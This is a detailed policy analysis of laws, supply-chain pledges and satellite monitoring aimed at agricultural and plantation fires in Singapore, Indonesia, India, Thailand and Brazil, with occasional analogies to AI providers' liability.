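Parliament amended the act on 4 November 2026 after a six-hour debate (Lim, 2026, *Singapore strengthens transboundary haze law with expanded investigative powers, stiffer penalties*). The maximum fine rose tenfold, to S$1 million a day and S$20 million in total. The S$20 million is about three and a half days of APP's operating profit.

Under the stricter new defence, a company must prove both that someone else caused the fire without its knowledge and that it took reasonable measures to prevent and fight the fire, according to AsiaOne's *Haze offenders could face $20m penalties as Singapore expands powers* (2026). A fire that poses a risk of haze in Singapore can now be enough for prosecution, even before any smoke arrives. Courts can try absent defendants in some circumstances. NEA can also seek a civil penalty of up to S$10 million instead of prosecuting, an option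 the government added because evidence abroad is hard to gather.

The larger change is that the minister can now "designate" a firm and restrict other businesses from trading with it or lending to it. Designation does not require a conviction; suspicion of an offence or ignoring a notice may be enough. Begum (2026), in *Singapore’s stronger haze law could make non-compliant companies ‘corporate pariahs’*, reports that the government can also put linked firms on notice to keep their supply chains free of haze-linked companies. Linked firms could include retailers that sell a designated firm's paper or palm oil.

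These powers turn banks and suppliers into gatekeepers. They also avoid the problem that defeated the earlier cases, because a Singapore court can reach a bank in Singapore even if it can't reach a plantation in Sumatra. But they give weaker protection to a company that has done nothing wrong, which could lose its bank before any court has heard the evidence.

Better information may matter more than the bigger fines. In October, NEA demanded information from ten Singapore-registered companies, including APP and the palm oil trader Wilmar. At the time, a representative who ignored such a notice risked a fine of up to S$5,000 and a month in jail, according to *NEA issues legal notices under haze law to 10 Singapore-based companies* (Hamzah and Begum, 2026). Under the amended act, NEA can make a company hire an outside assessor from an official panel to examine its business links and report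 directly to the agency. Disobeying that direction can cost up to S$1 million. Five Singapore-registered companies had already agreed to engage assessors by the end of October, CNA's *Haze probe* (2026) reported.

Eugene Tan, a law academic quoted in Begum's article on the amendments, expects companies to audit their suppliers but doubts the audits will find much, because reliable information from the ground is scarce. The environment minister, Grace Fu, told parliament that the changes would not guarantee successful prosecutions. Eco-Business' *Will Singapore's tougher haze law follow the money?* argues that the law's effect will depend on whether the first orders reach the groups behind the fires.

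### Indonesia's large judgments and small payments

Indonesia can act against fires on its land more directly than Singapore can, because its investigators can visit the burned land, its ministries issue the concessions, and its courts have jurisdiction over the companies. The government can also use Article 88 of Law 32 of 2009, which makes anyone whose activity seriously threatens the environment strictly liable for the damage.

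The government has won some large cases. In January 2014 a district court in Meulaboh, Aceh province, ordered the palm oil company Kallista Alam to pay 366 billion rupiah (about $30 million) for burning about 1,000 hectares of the Tripa peat swamp. About 114 billion was compensation and the rest was for restoring the land. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2015, but Kallista Alam had still not paid in 2018, when the Meulaboh court granted it protection from the court's own 2014 judgment. A higher court reversed that ruling.

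Indonesia's environment ministry did worse in its case against Bumi Mekar Hijau, the APP supplier that later appeared on both of Singapore's lists. It claimed 7.8 trillion rupiah over fires in 2014 on more than 20,000 hectares in South Sumatra. The district court rejected the entire claim, as AFP reported in *Indonesia to appeal rejection of $565 mn haze lawsuit* (2015). The judges reasoned that the burned land could still grow trees. An appeal court found the company liable in August 2016 but awarded 78.5 billion rupiah (about $6 million), 1% of the claim.

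The award against Kallista Alam works out at about $30,000 per hectare and the one against Bumi Mekar Hijau at about $300. The two are hard to reconcile, so a plantation company planning its next season would learn very little from them about what a fire will cost. The smaller award looks even smaller beside the World Bank's estimate of $16 billion in damage to Indonesia's economy from the 2015 fires.

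By 2019 the ministry had won judgments worth roughly 3 trillion rupiah (a little over $200 million) in fire cases but had collected only a few per cent of that. Strict liability makes a case easier to win, but the winner must still find the company's assets and get a local court to seize them. Plantation companies can also be thinly funded subsidiaries of rich groups, so the company that loses the case may itself be judgment-proof.

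Criminal cases have fared no better in some provinces. In July 2016 police in Riau, in Sumatra, announced that they had closed investigations of 15 companies that the environment ministry had linked to the 2015 fires, according to Eco-Business' *15 fire-linked firms escape prosecution in Indonesia’s Riau*. Luhut Pandjaitan, the senior minister in charge of pressing companies over the fires, promised to seek an explanation (Mongabay, 2016), but the president moved him to another post the next day.

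Companies have also challenged the liability rule itself. In 2017 trade associations for the palm oil and forestry industries asked the Constitutional Court to review Article 88, then withdrew the request after public criticism. In 2020 the Job Creation Law, a large package of business reforms, deleted the article's closing words, which said that the claimant need not prove fault. The article still contains the Indonesian term for strict liability, so the government can argue that the rule is unchanged, but defendants can now argue that claimants must prove fault.

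In 2024 eleven residents of South Sumatra, with support from Greenpeace and other groups, brought their own case against three pulpwood companies over years of smoke from the companies' land. Singapore has now served notices on the same three companies twice.

### India's fines on farmers

In December 2015 the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, banned the burning of crop residue in Delhi and four northern states, including Punjab and Haryana. Farmers faced a fine per fire of 2,500 rupees if they had less than two acres, 5,000 if they had two to five acres and 15,000 if they had more.

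Researchers at the London School of Economics, Ashoka University and the University of British Columbia used fire data from the states to measure the ban's effect. According to LSE's (2025) summary of the study, farmers set 30% fewer fires after the ban began, but the effect had almost disappeared within two to three years. Burning fell most in states that enforced the ban better. Shefali Khanna of LSE concluded that bans can work, but that a small chance of being fined did not deter farmers for long.

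The size of the fine matters as well as its likelihood. Suppose a farmer with four acres would have to pay 8,000 rupees to clear the stubble by machine. Burning it would be cheaper even if a 5,000-rupee fine were certain. The Indian government doubled the fines in November 2024, so this farmer would now risk a 10,000-rupee fine, but clearing by machine would be cheaper on average only if the chance of a fine were above 80%.

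But political pressure has limited farmers' liability. After mass protests by farmers, India's parliament exempted them from the criminal penalties in its 2021 law on air quality around Delhi, although they can still owe compensation. Farmers are a large voting bloc in Punjab, while the people who suffer most visibly from their smoke live in Delhi and don't vote in Punjab.

Dipoppa and Gulzar (2024) tested whether local officials respond to this kind of incentive in *Bureaucrat incentives reduce crop burning and child mortality in South Asia*, published in Nature. Officials in India and Pakistan are responsible for fires within their own district, but the wind determines whether the smoke pollutes that district or a neighbouring one. Because the wind changes for reasons unrelated to farming or politics, comparing fires on days with different winds shows what happens when only the location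 of the victims changes.

Using ten years of satellite data on wind and fires, Dipoppa and Gulzar found that fires rose by 15% when the wind was most likely to carry the smoke into neighbouring districts and fell by 14.5% when the smoke would stay in the same district. The pattern was stronger where officials had more capacity and stronger incentives to act. Action against burning also deterred others from burning, reducing later fires by a further 13%. They estimated that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of a baby's exposure to smoke before birth (nearly a tripling) adds 30 to 36 child deaths per 1,000 births.

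The study infers what officials did from the number of fires, so it cannot show which threats or visits reduced burning. Some of the recorded fall might also come from farmers burning in the evening, after the satellites that count fires have passed. But it is hard to explain why the number of fires would depend on wind direction unless officials could reduce fires and did so selectively. This also suggests that India's ban faded more because the authorities chose to stop pressing farmers than because farmers could not change.

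Singapore's dispute with Indonesia involves a similar gap between the regulator and the victims, which could also arise with AI. Officials in a country that is home to a large model provider benefit from its success, while many of the people its customers harm may live abroad.

### Who can be sued in Thailand

Section 96 of Thailand's 1992 environmental act places a form of strict liability for pollution on the owner or possessor of the source. For a maize fire, that is the farmer. The section does not cover the feed company that buys the maize, because the company does not own the field.

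In April 2023 a group of residents, academics and activists in Chiang Mai sued the prime minister and several state bodies in the city's administrative court for failing to use their powers against the haze. They argued that one of those bodies, the securities regulator, should have made listed companies disclose links to burning in their supply chains. In January 2024 the court ordered the prime minister and the National Environment Board to produce an emergency plan within 90 days. The ruling did not give victims a claim against any company.

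Clean-air legislation might make Thai companies answer for haze that crosses borders. Think Global Health describes a citizens' bill, backed by more than 26,000 signatures, that would penalize Thai entities for contributing to such haze. This would matter because Thai agribusiness groups have promoted maize growing in Myanmar and run sugar plantations in Cambodia and Laos. In October 2025, Thailand's House of Representatives passed a clean-air bill that combined several drafts. The bill was before the Senate when the prime minister dissolved parliament that December. Under the constitution, it can continue only if the new cabinet asks parliament to take it up again. Meanwhile, Thailand has begun to require maize importers to certify that farmers grew the maize without burning.

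### Poor farmers and distant buyers

Critics argue that burning bans punish the weakest people in the supply chain. Think Global Health makes this argument about Thailand, where the state threatens indebted smallholders with legal action while successive governments have shielded the large companies that profit. The companies also influence the decision to burn. Maize farmers under contract burn to meet production targets. Sugar cane farmers feel pressure to deliver to the mills on time, and their hired cutters, who are paid by output, often refuse to harvest unburned cane. Machines do less than 10% of the harvesting because most growers cannot afford them. After Thailand banned cane burning in 2019, many farmers burned at night.

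One argument against exempting farmers altogether is that they decide whether to light the fire, and the Indian evidence suggests that they respond when they expect a fine. An exemption would give up that effect. Penalizing buyers may also hurt farmers. A feed mill liable for every fire could stop buying from small farms that cannot prove how they cleared their land, much as an AI provider worried about liability might drop its smaller customers. Those farmers might prefer an occasional fine to losing their only buyer.

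Neither point justifies leaving the buyer out. The Indian study measured whether fines reduce burning, but fines can do that and still be more expensive than having a mill pay for harvesters. A mill can spread that cost over millions of chickens, whereas many farmers in Mae Cham have almost no savings. A rule for farmers alone also leaves the buyer free to set prices and delivery dates that make burning the only affordable choice. Similarly, in Laufer and colleagues' model, a safety rule for specialists alone let the general developer do less on safety.

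Legislators can exempt small farmers and still control fires, but they need to keep companies from abusing the exemption. Indonesia's 2009 law lets a household burn up to two hectares for local crops if it stops the fire from spreading. An exemption like this makes it easy for a plantation company to blame small farmers for fires. Singapore's drafters anticipated this and barred companies from blaming customary landholders with whom they had farming agreements. Most of these laws, however, do not make a mill answer for fires set by the independent farmers it buys from.

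## Traceability systems and sourcing pledges: what field evaluations found

Some large buyers have gone beyond what burning laws require of them by pledging to refuse crops from burned or newly cleared land, which they can do only if they know where a crop grew. An evaluation of a pledge needs to establish whether suppliers followed it and whether they would have acted differently without it. Company reports usually cover only whether suppliers followed it.

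### How a buyer traces maize to a field

A feed mill that wants to trace its maize has to see past the local traders, or collectors, who supply it. Nation Thailand's *Thailand's Business Giants Unite to Stamp Out Agricultural Burning* (2026) describes the tracing systems of Bangkok Produce, which buys maize for the Charoen Pokphand group (CP), and of the technology firm AXONS. Together they work roughly like this:

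1. The farmer registers. AXONS confirms the person's identity by facial recognition.
2. The company records the boundaries of each plot with GPS coordinates.
3. Software examines past satellite images of the plot and watches for new fires while the crop grows. If it detects a hotspot, a point of unusual heat, it alerts a field agent.
4. The collector records which farms supplied each lot of grain, and the record travels with the lot to the mill. Some companies store it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes easy to detect.
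5. The mill refuses any lot that it cannot trace to registered, unburned land.

Outside certifiers then check a sample. Control Union Thailand examines documents and looks for burn scars in satellite images, aiming for 95% confidence in its findings. For example, if one farm in twenty burned its fields, an auditor who checks 59 farms at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

The collector's records are the hardest part to trust, because collectors mix grain from many farms. A blockchain can show that nobody changed an entry, but not that the entry was true. Yields offer a partial check. A farmer with 10 rai of registered land, at 800 kilograms per rai, should harvest about 8 tonnes, so a sale of 12 tonnes would suggest that 4 came from elsewhere. A collector could still record burned maize as coming from a clean farm that had a poor harvest, much as Brazilian cattle dealers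 launder animals through clean ranches.

Another difficulty is that farmers sell the maize months before they burn the stalks. A mill buying in December can check whether the farmer burned before planting that crop, but not whether the farmer will burn the stalks afterward. If that happens, the mill's only sanction is to refuse the next harvest.

### CP's figures and farmers' accounts

CP Foods, the group's food company, says in a statement that CP began building its system in 2017 and extended it to Myanmar in 2020. It also says that CP has a rule against buying maize linked to forest clearing or burning, and that CP can trace all the maize in its Thai feed business and all the maize it buys in Myanmar.

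CP Foods reports that 100% of its maize comes from land free of deforestation, but it gives no equivalent figure for burning, which the rule also covers. When satellite images show fires, its staff advise farmers to stop burning. By April 2026 the CP group had announced a stricter condition. Thiti Lujintanon, who runs its feed ingredients business, said that no batch may have any connection to burning and that CP would refuse suppliers who could not show where their maize came from.

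The environmental news site Mekong Eye reported mixed accounts of the system from southern Shan State in Myanmar. One farmer said that experts from Thailand had trained local growers to manage without fire, and that they had stopped burning because it damages the soil. Another said that only four to six people handled verification in his area, too few to enrol every farmer. A local activist said that many farmers did not know about the system and that some buyers never asked where maize came from. The interviews predate Thailand's 2026 import rule, and three people are too few to represent the area's more than 5,000 maize farmers.

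CP's figures and these accounts can both be accurate. CP reports on the maize it buys, while farmers who burn may sell to someone else. This is leakage, in which the harmful activity moves to where the rule doesn't apply. CP may still profit from those farmers by selling them seed, because it and Myanma Awba together supply about 85% of Myanmar's maize seed. Tracing only the grain CP buys would miss fields planted with CP seed if the crop went to another buyer.

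The farmers also explained why they burn. Representatives of an agricultural company arrive each February to sign contracts, and deliver seed and fertiliser by April. Farmers repay the cost after harvest, with interest if they are late. The contracts usually do not cover the cost of clearing the stalks, so farmers short of money burn them.

### Thailand's burn-free import rule

Thailand needs about 9 million tonnes of maize a year for animal feed and grows about half of that. Since 1 January 2026, importers have had to certify that their maize is burn-free. According to Nation Thailand's *Thailand Imposes ‘Burn-Free’ Mandate on Corn Imports to Combat PM2.5 Crisis* (2026), an importer can either write its own certificate, listing the planting locations and yields, or submit documents from the exporting country's authorities or an accredited international body. Importers must keep their records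 for at least five years so that the agriculture ministry can audit them.

Under self-certification, importers report on themselves, and the announced penalties are light. Nation Thailand's *Corn importers required to show proof of no-burning farming from next year* (2025) reports that an importer caught with burned maize receives a warning and loses its licence only at the third violation. If audits caught one burned shipment in ten, an importer could bring in about 30 on average before losing its licence.

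The five-year duty partly makes up for this. Satellite images remain in archives, so an official who has a plot's location can check it long after the maize has been made into chicken feed, but only if the importer listed the right plot.

Under its proposed clean-air law, the Thai government plans a stricter rule that would accept only certificates issued by exporting governments. Myanmar may not be ready to issue them. At a meeting in Chiang Mai in May 2026, officials were still discussing how Myanmar might set up an authority to do so, according to Thai-German Cooperation's *SEACAI supports Thailand-Myanmar cooperation under Clear Sky Strategy on zero-burning agriculture* (2026). In the meantime, Thailand's Department of Agriculture checks the self-declarations. If the stricter rule took effect before Myanmar could issue certificates, it might shut out farmers in Shan State who don't burn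 along with those who do.

In April 2026 more than 100 organisations, including CP, the sugar company Mitr Phol and Nestlé, signed a declaration promising zero burning and complete traceability for crops such as rice, maize and sugar cane. The declaration also covers crops grown inside Thailand. The seven commitments that Nation Thailand lists include no deadline and no penalty for companies that fail to meet them. The first burning season after the signing will be in early 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether the declaration has reduced fires.

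### Palm oil: keeping a promise without changing the outcome

Palm oil has a longer record, and researchers have compared plantations inside and outside its certification schemes. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) certifies growers who pass outside audits. Its standard protects primary forest and requires growers to avoid using fire.

Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, compared certified and uncertified plantations using satellite data from 2001 to 2015. Their full dataset included 2,331 plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometres. They matched certified plantations with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time, because companies choose whether to seek a certificate and the careful ones may be the likeliest to apply, which would bias a simple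 comparison.

Certification cut the rate of deforestation by a third, from an estimated 9.8% of remaining forest a year to 6.6%. But this saved only about 21 square kilometres of forest, because companies mostly certified old plantations with little forest left to clear. By 2015 certified plantations held less than 1% of the forest remaining on Indonesian oil palm plantations. Some companies also appeared to clear land early, before certification would restrict them, although new plantations clear forest at that stage anyway.

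Carlson and colleagues found no effect on fires that they could attribute to certification. Certified plantations had fewer fires, but the gap had opened several years before they were certified, so the two groups were not following the similar trends that a valid comparison requires. Some companies might have reduced burning to prepare for an audit, which would count in the scheme's favour, but the data are not enough to distinguish them from companies that were already careful.

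Evidence from timber is similar. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, found that certification by the Forest Stewardship Council reduced deforestation in Indonesian Borneo by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 but had no statistically significant effect on fires.

Many palm oil companies have gone further than certification and pledged to keep all deforestation out of their supply chains. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance*, tested the pledges with records of who owned each mill and who bought from it. Between 2001–2012 and 2018–2020, deforestation fell from 7.10% to 0.48% a year on plantations linked to mills whose owners had made a pledge, and from 7.12% to 0.62% on plantations linked to mills whose owners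 had not. A company with a pledge could truthfully report the drop as a success, but Stigler and colleagues concluded that the pledges had added nothing, and that economic conditions and government policy had made clearing less attractive to everyone.

That conclusion is less certain for pledges by buyers than for pledges by owners. A refining company bought from 138 mills a year on average, and a link between a refiner and a mill had only a 47% chance of lasting to the next year. Plantations that sold to refiners without a pledge one year might sell to a refiner with one the next, so the comparison group may have been partly affected by the pledges. The finding still shows why CP's 100% figure, even if correct, cannot establish that tracing changed how farmers behave.

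### The Amazon soy moratorium

The strongest evidence that a sourcing pledge can work comes from Brazil. In 2006 Greenpeace linked three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to deforestation in the Amazon. Within months, associations whose members handled 90% of the soy trade there agreed not to buy soy from newly deforested land. The cut-off date for deforestation later became July 2008.

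Each year, a working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies commissioned maps of soy fields and compared them with the government's satellite record of deforestation. Its monitoring covered 98% of the soy area in the 2018/19 season, according to Rausch's case study in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The group used a public register of rural properties to identify the farms responsible, then put violators on a list that every trader had to consult before buying.

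Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, compared deforestation before and after 2006 on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, because the moratorium should matter mainly where soy can grow. To avoid mistaking a fall in soy prices for an effect of the moratorium, they made the same comparison in the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, where the moratorium did not apply. Annual deforestation on soy-suitable land fell by 0.98 percentage points relative to other land in the Amazon and by 0.42 in the Cerrado. After accounting for other factors, they attributed a reduction of 0.66 points to the moratorium.

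This amounted to 35% less deforestation than would otherwise have occurred, sparing about 18,000 (±9,000) square kilometres of forest over ten years. The pact accounts for about a quarter of the total decline in deforestation on soy land. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that clearing had moved to nearby areas outside the pact, though they could not rule out leakage further away.

They also compared places with different kinds of enforcement:

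| What applied to the land | Change in annual deforestation |
|---|---|
| The moratorium alone | −0.16 points (not statistically significant) |
| The public register alone | −0.05 points (not statistically significant) |
| The moratorium and the register | −1.15 points |
| The moratorium and the working group's monitoring | −1.14 points |
| All three | −1.53 points |

The traders' pledge had no detectable effect where nobody could link a clearing to a farm, and the register had no measurable effect until buyers were ready to act on it.

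The moratorium did not restrict burning, however. A soy farmer could burn stubble on an old field every year and still sell to every trader. The moratorium's results show what buyers can do about a harm they can detect, and clearing is much easier to detect than a stubble fire because a felled forest shows up in satellite images for years.

The pact has since collapsed. Farmers had long complained that it was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property. Brazil's competition authority labelled it anticompetitive in 2025 (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026, *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*). Leading soy states passed laws taking tax benefits away from participating companies, and the major traders withdrew in January 2026. On 12 August, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld those laws and also found the pact itself constitutional (Sá Pessoa,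 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). Traders may therefore keep such an agreement, but states may take away their tax benefits for doing so. The traders' association welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense, and at the end of November Garattoni (2026), in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, still described it as abandoned.

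In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) forecast that the moratorium's end could lead to as much as 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over the next decade. Valor International puts that at 17% more than the area cleared in the past ten years. Testing the forecast will take several seasons of satellite data.

The farmers' complaint has some force, because companies that buy nearly all of a crop can impose a rule on its growers that no legislature passed. But that market power also made the agreement effective, since a farmer who broke the rule had almost nobody else to sell to. AI providers could face the same dilemma. If the largest ones jointly agreed to refuse certain customers, a competition authority might treat the agreement as a cartel, but a provider that refused them alone would lose them to its rivals.

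### Paying farmers not to burn

A pledge to refuse burned crops raises the cost of burning but does nothing to pay for the alternative. Researchers working in Punjab tested the opposite approach. Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Money (Not) to Burn*, ran a randomised trial with 1,668 rice farmers in 171 villages during the 2019 season. They randomly assigned each village to one of three groups:

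- Farmers in the first group received no offer.
- The second group could sign a standard contract, which paid 800 or 1,600 rupees per acre after an inspector confirmed that the farmer had not burned.
- The third group could sign a contract worth 800 rupees per acre in total, with a quarter or half of it paid within days of signing. Farmers kept this first payment even if they later burned.

In theory, the contract that paid half in advance should have worked worse. Under the basic standard contract, a farmer with five acres could earn 4,000 rupees, all of it dependent on not burning. With half paid in advance, only 2,000 rupees depended on not burning.

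About 72% of farmers in both groups signed, but only 8.5% of those offered the standard contract met its terms, compared with about 18% of those offered money in advance. Many farmers never asked for an inspection, so the researchers also used satellite images to estimate who had burned. Farmers offered the standard contract burned about as much as those offered nothing, so its payments went to people who would have avoided burning without them. The share who did not burn was 8 to 11.5 percentage points higher among farmers offered money in advance than among those offered nothing. Even at 1,600 rupees, the standard contract had lower compliance than either version with an advance.

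The extra farmers who stopped burning seem to have switched to balers, machines that bundle the straw for removal. The advance may have helped them more by building trust than by easing a shortage of cash. At the start, only 13% of farmers said they fully trusted the government, and farmers offered an advance were about 7 percentage points more likely to be sure that the remaining payment would arrive. Renting a baler for five acres cost about 5,000 rupees, more than most farmers had in savings, but the advance covered at most 40% of the rental, and farmers who received it were no less likely to say that a shortage of cash had limited their choices.

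The programme saved lives cheaply, at $3,600 to $5,400 each. But more than two-thirds of farmers offered an advance still burned, and the trial covered one season in two districts. The programme also depended on inspectors reaching each field in the few days between clearing and ploughing, after which signs of burning are soon hard to see.

In November 2019 a court ordered Punjab's state government to pay farmers about 2,500 rupees per acre for not burning, more than three times the trial's basic rate. Jack and colleagues report that the state relied on farmers' own declarations that they had not burned, and suspended the scheme within weeks over doubts about them. Thailand's import rule also begins with self-declaration, but importers have to give plot locations that an official can check.

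### Which features mattered

Having few buyers helped only where the buyers also knew their suppliers. By 2020, companies with zero-deforestation pledges controlled about 83% of palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, close to the soy traders' 90%. Yet Stigler and colleagues found that the pledges had no added effect. Refiners changed mills often, and the researchers could use the available records to trace only about a fifth of plantations to a mill and then to a refiner. The soy traders, by contrast, all worked from one list of named farms. CP resembles the soy traders within its own supply chain, but a farmer it turns away in Shan State may find another buyer that doesn't check its suppliers.

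Monitoring that buyers did not control also made a difference in Brazil, where the government published deforestation data that traders, campaigners and officials all accepted. Thai companies hold most of the plot maps and fire alerts in their own systems, so outsiders cannot check their figures. The import rule could change this if the ministry uses its right to inspect the records and publishes what it finds. Fires need to be checked sooner than land clearing because the evidence in the field can disappear within days.

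Suppliers also have to believe that a buyer will turn them away. In Brazil, the published list and the traders' shared refusal to buy made that threat credible. Thai importers can receive two warnings before they risk losing their licence. An AI provider's usage policy is a similar promise to cut off customers who cause harm, and it will deter them only if they expect the provider to notice the harm and close their accounts.

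Farmers also need an affordable alternative to the banned practice. Soy farmers could obey the moratorium by planting on old pasture, which was plentiful, but a maize farmer on a steep hillside has no such option. Sudarat Rojphongkasem of the Mae Fah Luang Foundation, a Thai development organisation, argued at the signing of the April declaration that farmers who stop burning need better returns, and that highland communities also need secure land rights and help moving to other crops. A mill that refuses burned maize but offers the same price for clean maize leaves the farmer to pay for the change. The Punjab trial suggests that the mill should pay part of the cost before the harvest, while the farmer is still deciding what to do with the stalks. The equivalent for an AI provider might be to forbid small toymakers to sell unsafe toys and also give them a tested child-safety filter.

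## Satellite and trade records: how monitored producers evade checks

Governments and buyers check producers mainly through satellite images and through documents that the producers or their customers fill in. A producer who knows how a check works can often pass it and continue the banned practice. Producers usually do this by changing when the practice happens, which intermediary handles the goods, which place appears in the records, or who the owner is.

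| What changes | Example | Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Indian farmers burn after the monitoring satellites have passed | Evening patrols and drones | Evening burning still surged in late October 2026 |
| Intermediary | Brazilian ranchers pass cattle through a clean ranch | Slaughterhouses check the ranch that sells to them | Much cleaner direct suppliers, but only a modest fall in deforestation |
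| Place | A rancher leaves cleared land out of the registered boundary | Public land registers | Less clearing on land registered early, more on other land |
| Identity | Employees hold a supplier's shares on behalf of a larger group | A register of true owners | Little so far, because companies report their own owners |

### Counting fires from space

India bans the burning of crop residue, and its officials look for fires mainly by satellite. In August 2021 the Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM), a central body that oversees air pollution around Delhi, adopted one counting method for Punjab, Haryana and neighbouring states, according to ThePrint's *Are farm fires going uncounted?* The method uses two heat sensors, MODIS and VIIRS, on polar-orbiting satellites that cross each part of the Earth at roughly the same local time every day. Over northern India they pass between 10:30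 am and 1:30 pm, and again twelve hours later. If a farmer lights a field at 5 pm and the fire is out by 8 pm, neither pass records it.

A geostationary satellite flies about 36,000 kilometres above the equator and keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so it can photograph the same fields all day. But each of its pixels covers a large area. A third method looks for the scar that a fire leaves behind. Rafiuddin, Ignatious and Rishikesh P. (2025), in *Why satellites may be undercounting Punjab's farm fires*, set out the trade-offs:

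| Method | How often it covers a field | Size of one pixel | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat sensors on polar-orbiting satellites | At most twice a day per sensor | 100 hectares (MODIS) or 14 hectares (VIIRS) | Fires between passes |
| Heat sensors on geostationary satellites | Every few minutes | Several square kilometres | Small fires, and which farm burned |
| Burn-scar maps from the Sentinel-2 satellites | Every five days | 10 to 20 metres across | Scars under cloud, and scars that disappear before the next pass |

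The average farm in Punjab covers four hectares, so a MODIS pixel can hold 25 farms, and the sensor counts several fires in one pixel as one. A geostationary pixel four kilometres across holds about 400 farms. It can show that there were fires in a district at 5 pm, but officials could not fine anyone on that evidence.

The standard satellite fire count was low even before farmers changed their habits. In *Monitoring Crop Residue Burning Better*, Ignatious, Rishikesh P. and Rafiuddin (2025) examined detailed commercial images of 74 square kilometres of Punjab, taken on two consecutive days in November 2020, and found 169 burnt fields. VIIRS had recorded seven fires there and MODIS none. The comparison covers a single small area, the only one for which they could find images from consecutive days.

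An undercount like this does not distort the trend if the share of fires missed stays constant. If satellites always detected one fire in twenty, the count would halve when the number of fires halved. The official figures became misleading because the share of fires that satellites detected fell sharply.

### The move to the evening

Scientists at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) compared fire counts from two satellite sensors, VIIRS and SEVIRI, for 2020 to 2024. SEVIRI, on a European geostationary satellite, produces an image every 15 minutes. The Tribune's *Farmers shift stubble-burning time to dodge satellite tracking* reports that the peak of burning moved from 1:30 pm in 2020 to 5 pm in 2024. Over the same years, the VIIRS count fell by an average of 18,883 fires a year, while the SEVIRI count rose by 43 a year, effectively no change.

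The Indian research group iFOREST found a similar result with two more seasons of data. In Punjab, more than 90% of large fires in 2024 and 2025 occurred after 3 pm, up from 3% in 2021, according to The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025). In Haryana, most large fires have occurred after 3 pm since 2019.

Both groups used SEVIRI, so a fault in that sensor could have misled both. But *Timing the Flames* (2026) found the same shift with a South Korean satellite, GEO-KOMPSAT-2A. Its author, Hiren Jethva of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, is an atmospheric scientist who looked for pixels with an unusually strong signal at a wavelength of 3.8 micrometres, where fires stand out, compared with their signal at 11.2 micrometres. Burning began to move towards the late afternoon in 2022. MODIS now records some of these fires because the orbit of one of its satellites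 has drifted, but it still misses many lit around 4 pm or later.

Air monitors on the ground provide the best independent check on satellite fire counts. The Japanese-led Aakash project put 30 low-cost monitors in rural Punjab, Haryana and Delhi. Shaastra's *No smoke without fire* (2026) reports that their readings were high in 2024 even though satellite counts had fallen sharply. When the researchers changed their computer model so that burning peaked at 6:30 pm, its results matched the monitors much better.

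Burning later in the day may also do more harm. In the evening, the layer of air in which smoke mixes becomes shallower and its winds weaken, so particles build up near the ground overnight. A monitoring system that leads farmers to burn at dusk instead of noon can therefore worsen the pollution it is meant to reduce, even if the number of fires stays the same.

### How much burning really fell

India's government told parliament that fires in Punjab and Haryana fell by about 90% between the 2022 and 2025 seasons. *90% Plunge in Stubble Burning in Punjab, Haryana, Reports Centre* (2026) shows that the government was still describing the 2021 protocol as its basis for counting fires. CAQM credited the drop to state action plans, straw-clearing machinery and strict enforcement.

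Burn scars show a smaller improvement. iFOREST estimated that the burnt area in Punjab fell by 37%, from 31,447 square kilometres in 2022 to about 20,000 in 2025. In Haryana it fell by 25% between 2019 and 2025, though not steadily.

The official count of fires can fall much faster than the actual number if farmers burn at times when satellites detect fewer fires. Suppose farmers in one district lit 300 fires in 2022 and satellites recorded 20% of them, or 60. In 2025 they lit 200 fires, mostly in the evening, and satellites recorded 3%, or 6. The official count would have fallen by 90%, while the actual number of fires fell by a third.

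The burnt-area figures also have problems. Punjab plants about 31,000 square kilometres of rice, so the 2022 estimate implies that farmers burned nearly every field, which seems too high. A 2022 survey cited by Ignatious and colleagues found that 58% of Punjab's farmers used machines to work straw back into the soil. More than half of those farmers burned some loose straw first, but the rest apparently did not. Ignatious and colleagues' own scar maps were 75% accurate, and they list irrigated fields that look burnt as a source of error. iFOREST's trend may still be about right if its method has a similar fault every year, but its comparison for Punjab starts from the worst year, which makes the improvement look larger.

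The geostationary data support a fall in burning since 2022 but contradict the official account of the latest seasons. Jethva told NASA that 2025 had fewer fires than 2021, 2022 or 2023 but more than 2019, 2020 or 2024. The government reported 53% fewer fires in 2025 than in 2024, with 5,114 in Punjab. Madhya Pradesh, a state further south that gets less attention, recorded 17,067.

Sachin Ghude, who heads Delhi's pollution forecasting system, agrees that burnt area is a better measure than fire counts. He told The Wire that his system still uses polar-orbiting satellites because forecasts need same-day data and burn-scar maps take several days.

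### Whether farmers meant to evade

The ISRO scientists called the change "an informed adjustment by farmers" to avoid the polar-orbiting sensors, partly because the daily window of burning became much narrower as it moved, which suggests that farmers were aiming for particular hours. The shift in Punjab also followed CAQM's adoption of the standard method in 2021. ThePrint had earlier reported on farmers who deliberately changed their hours, and CAQM's *Direction No. 99* (2026) accepts that "some farmers" burn late in the evening to avoid satellites.

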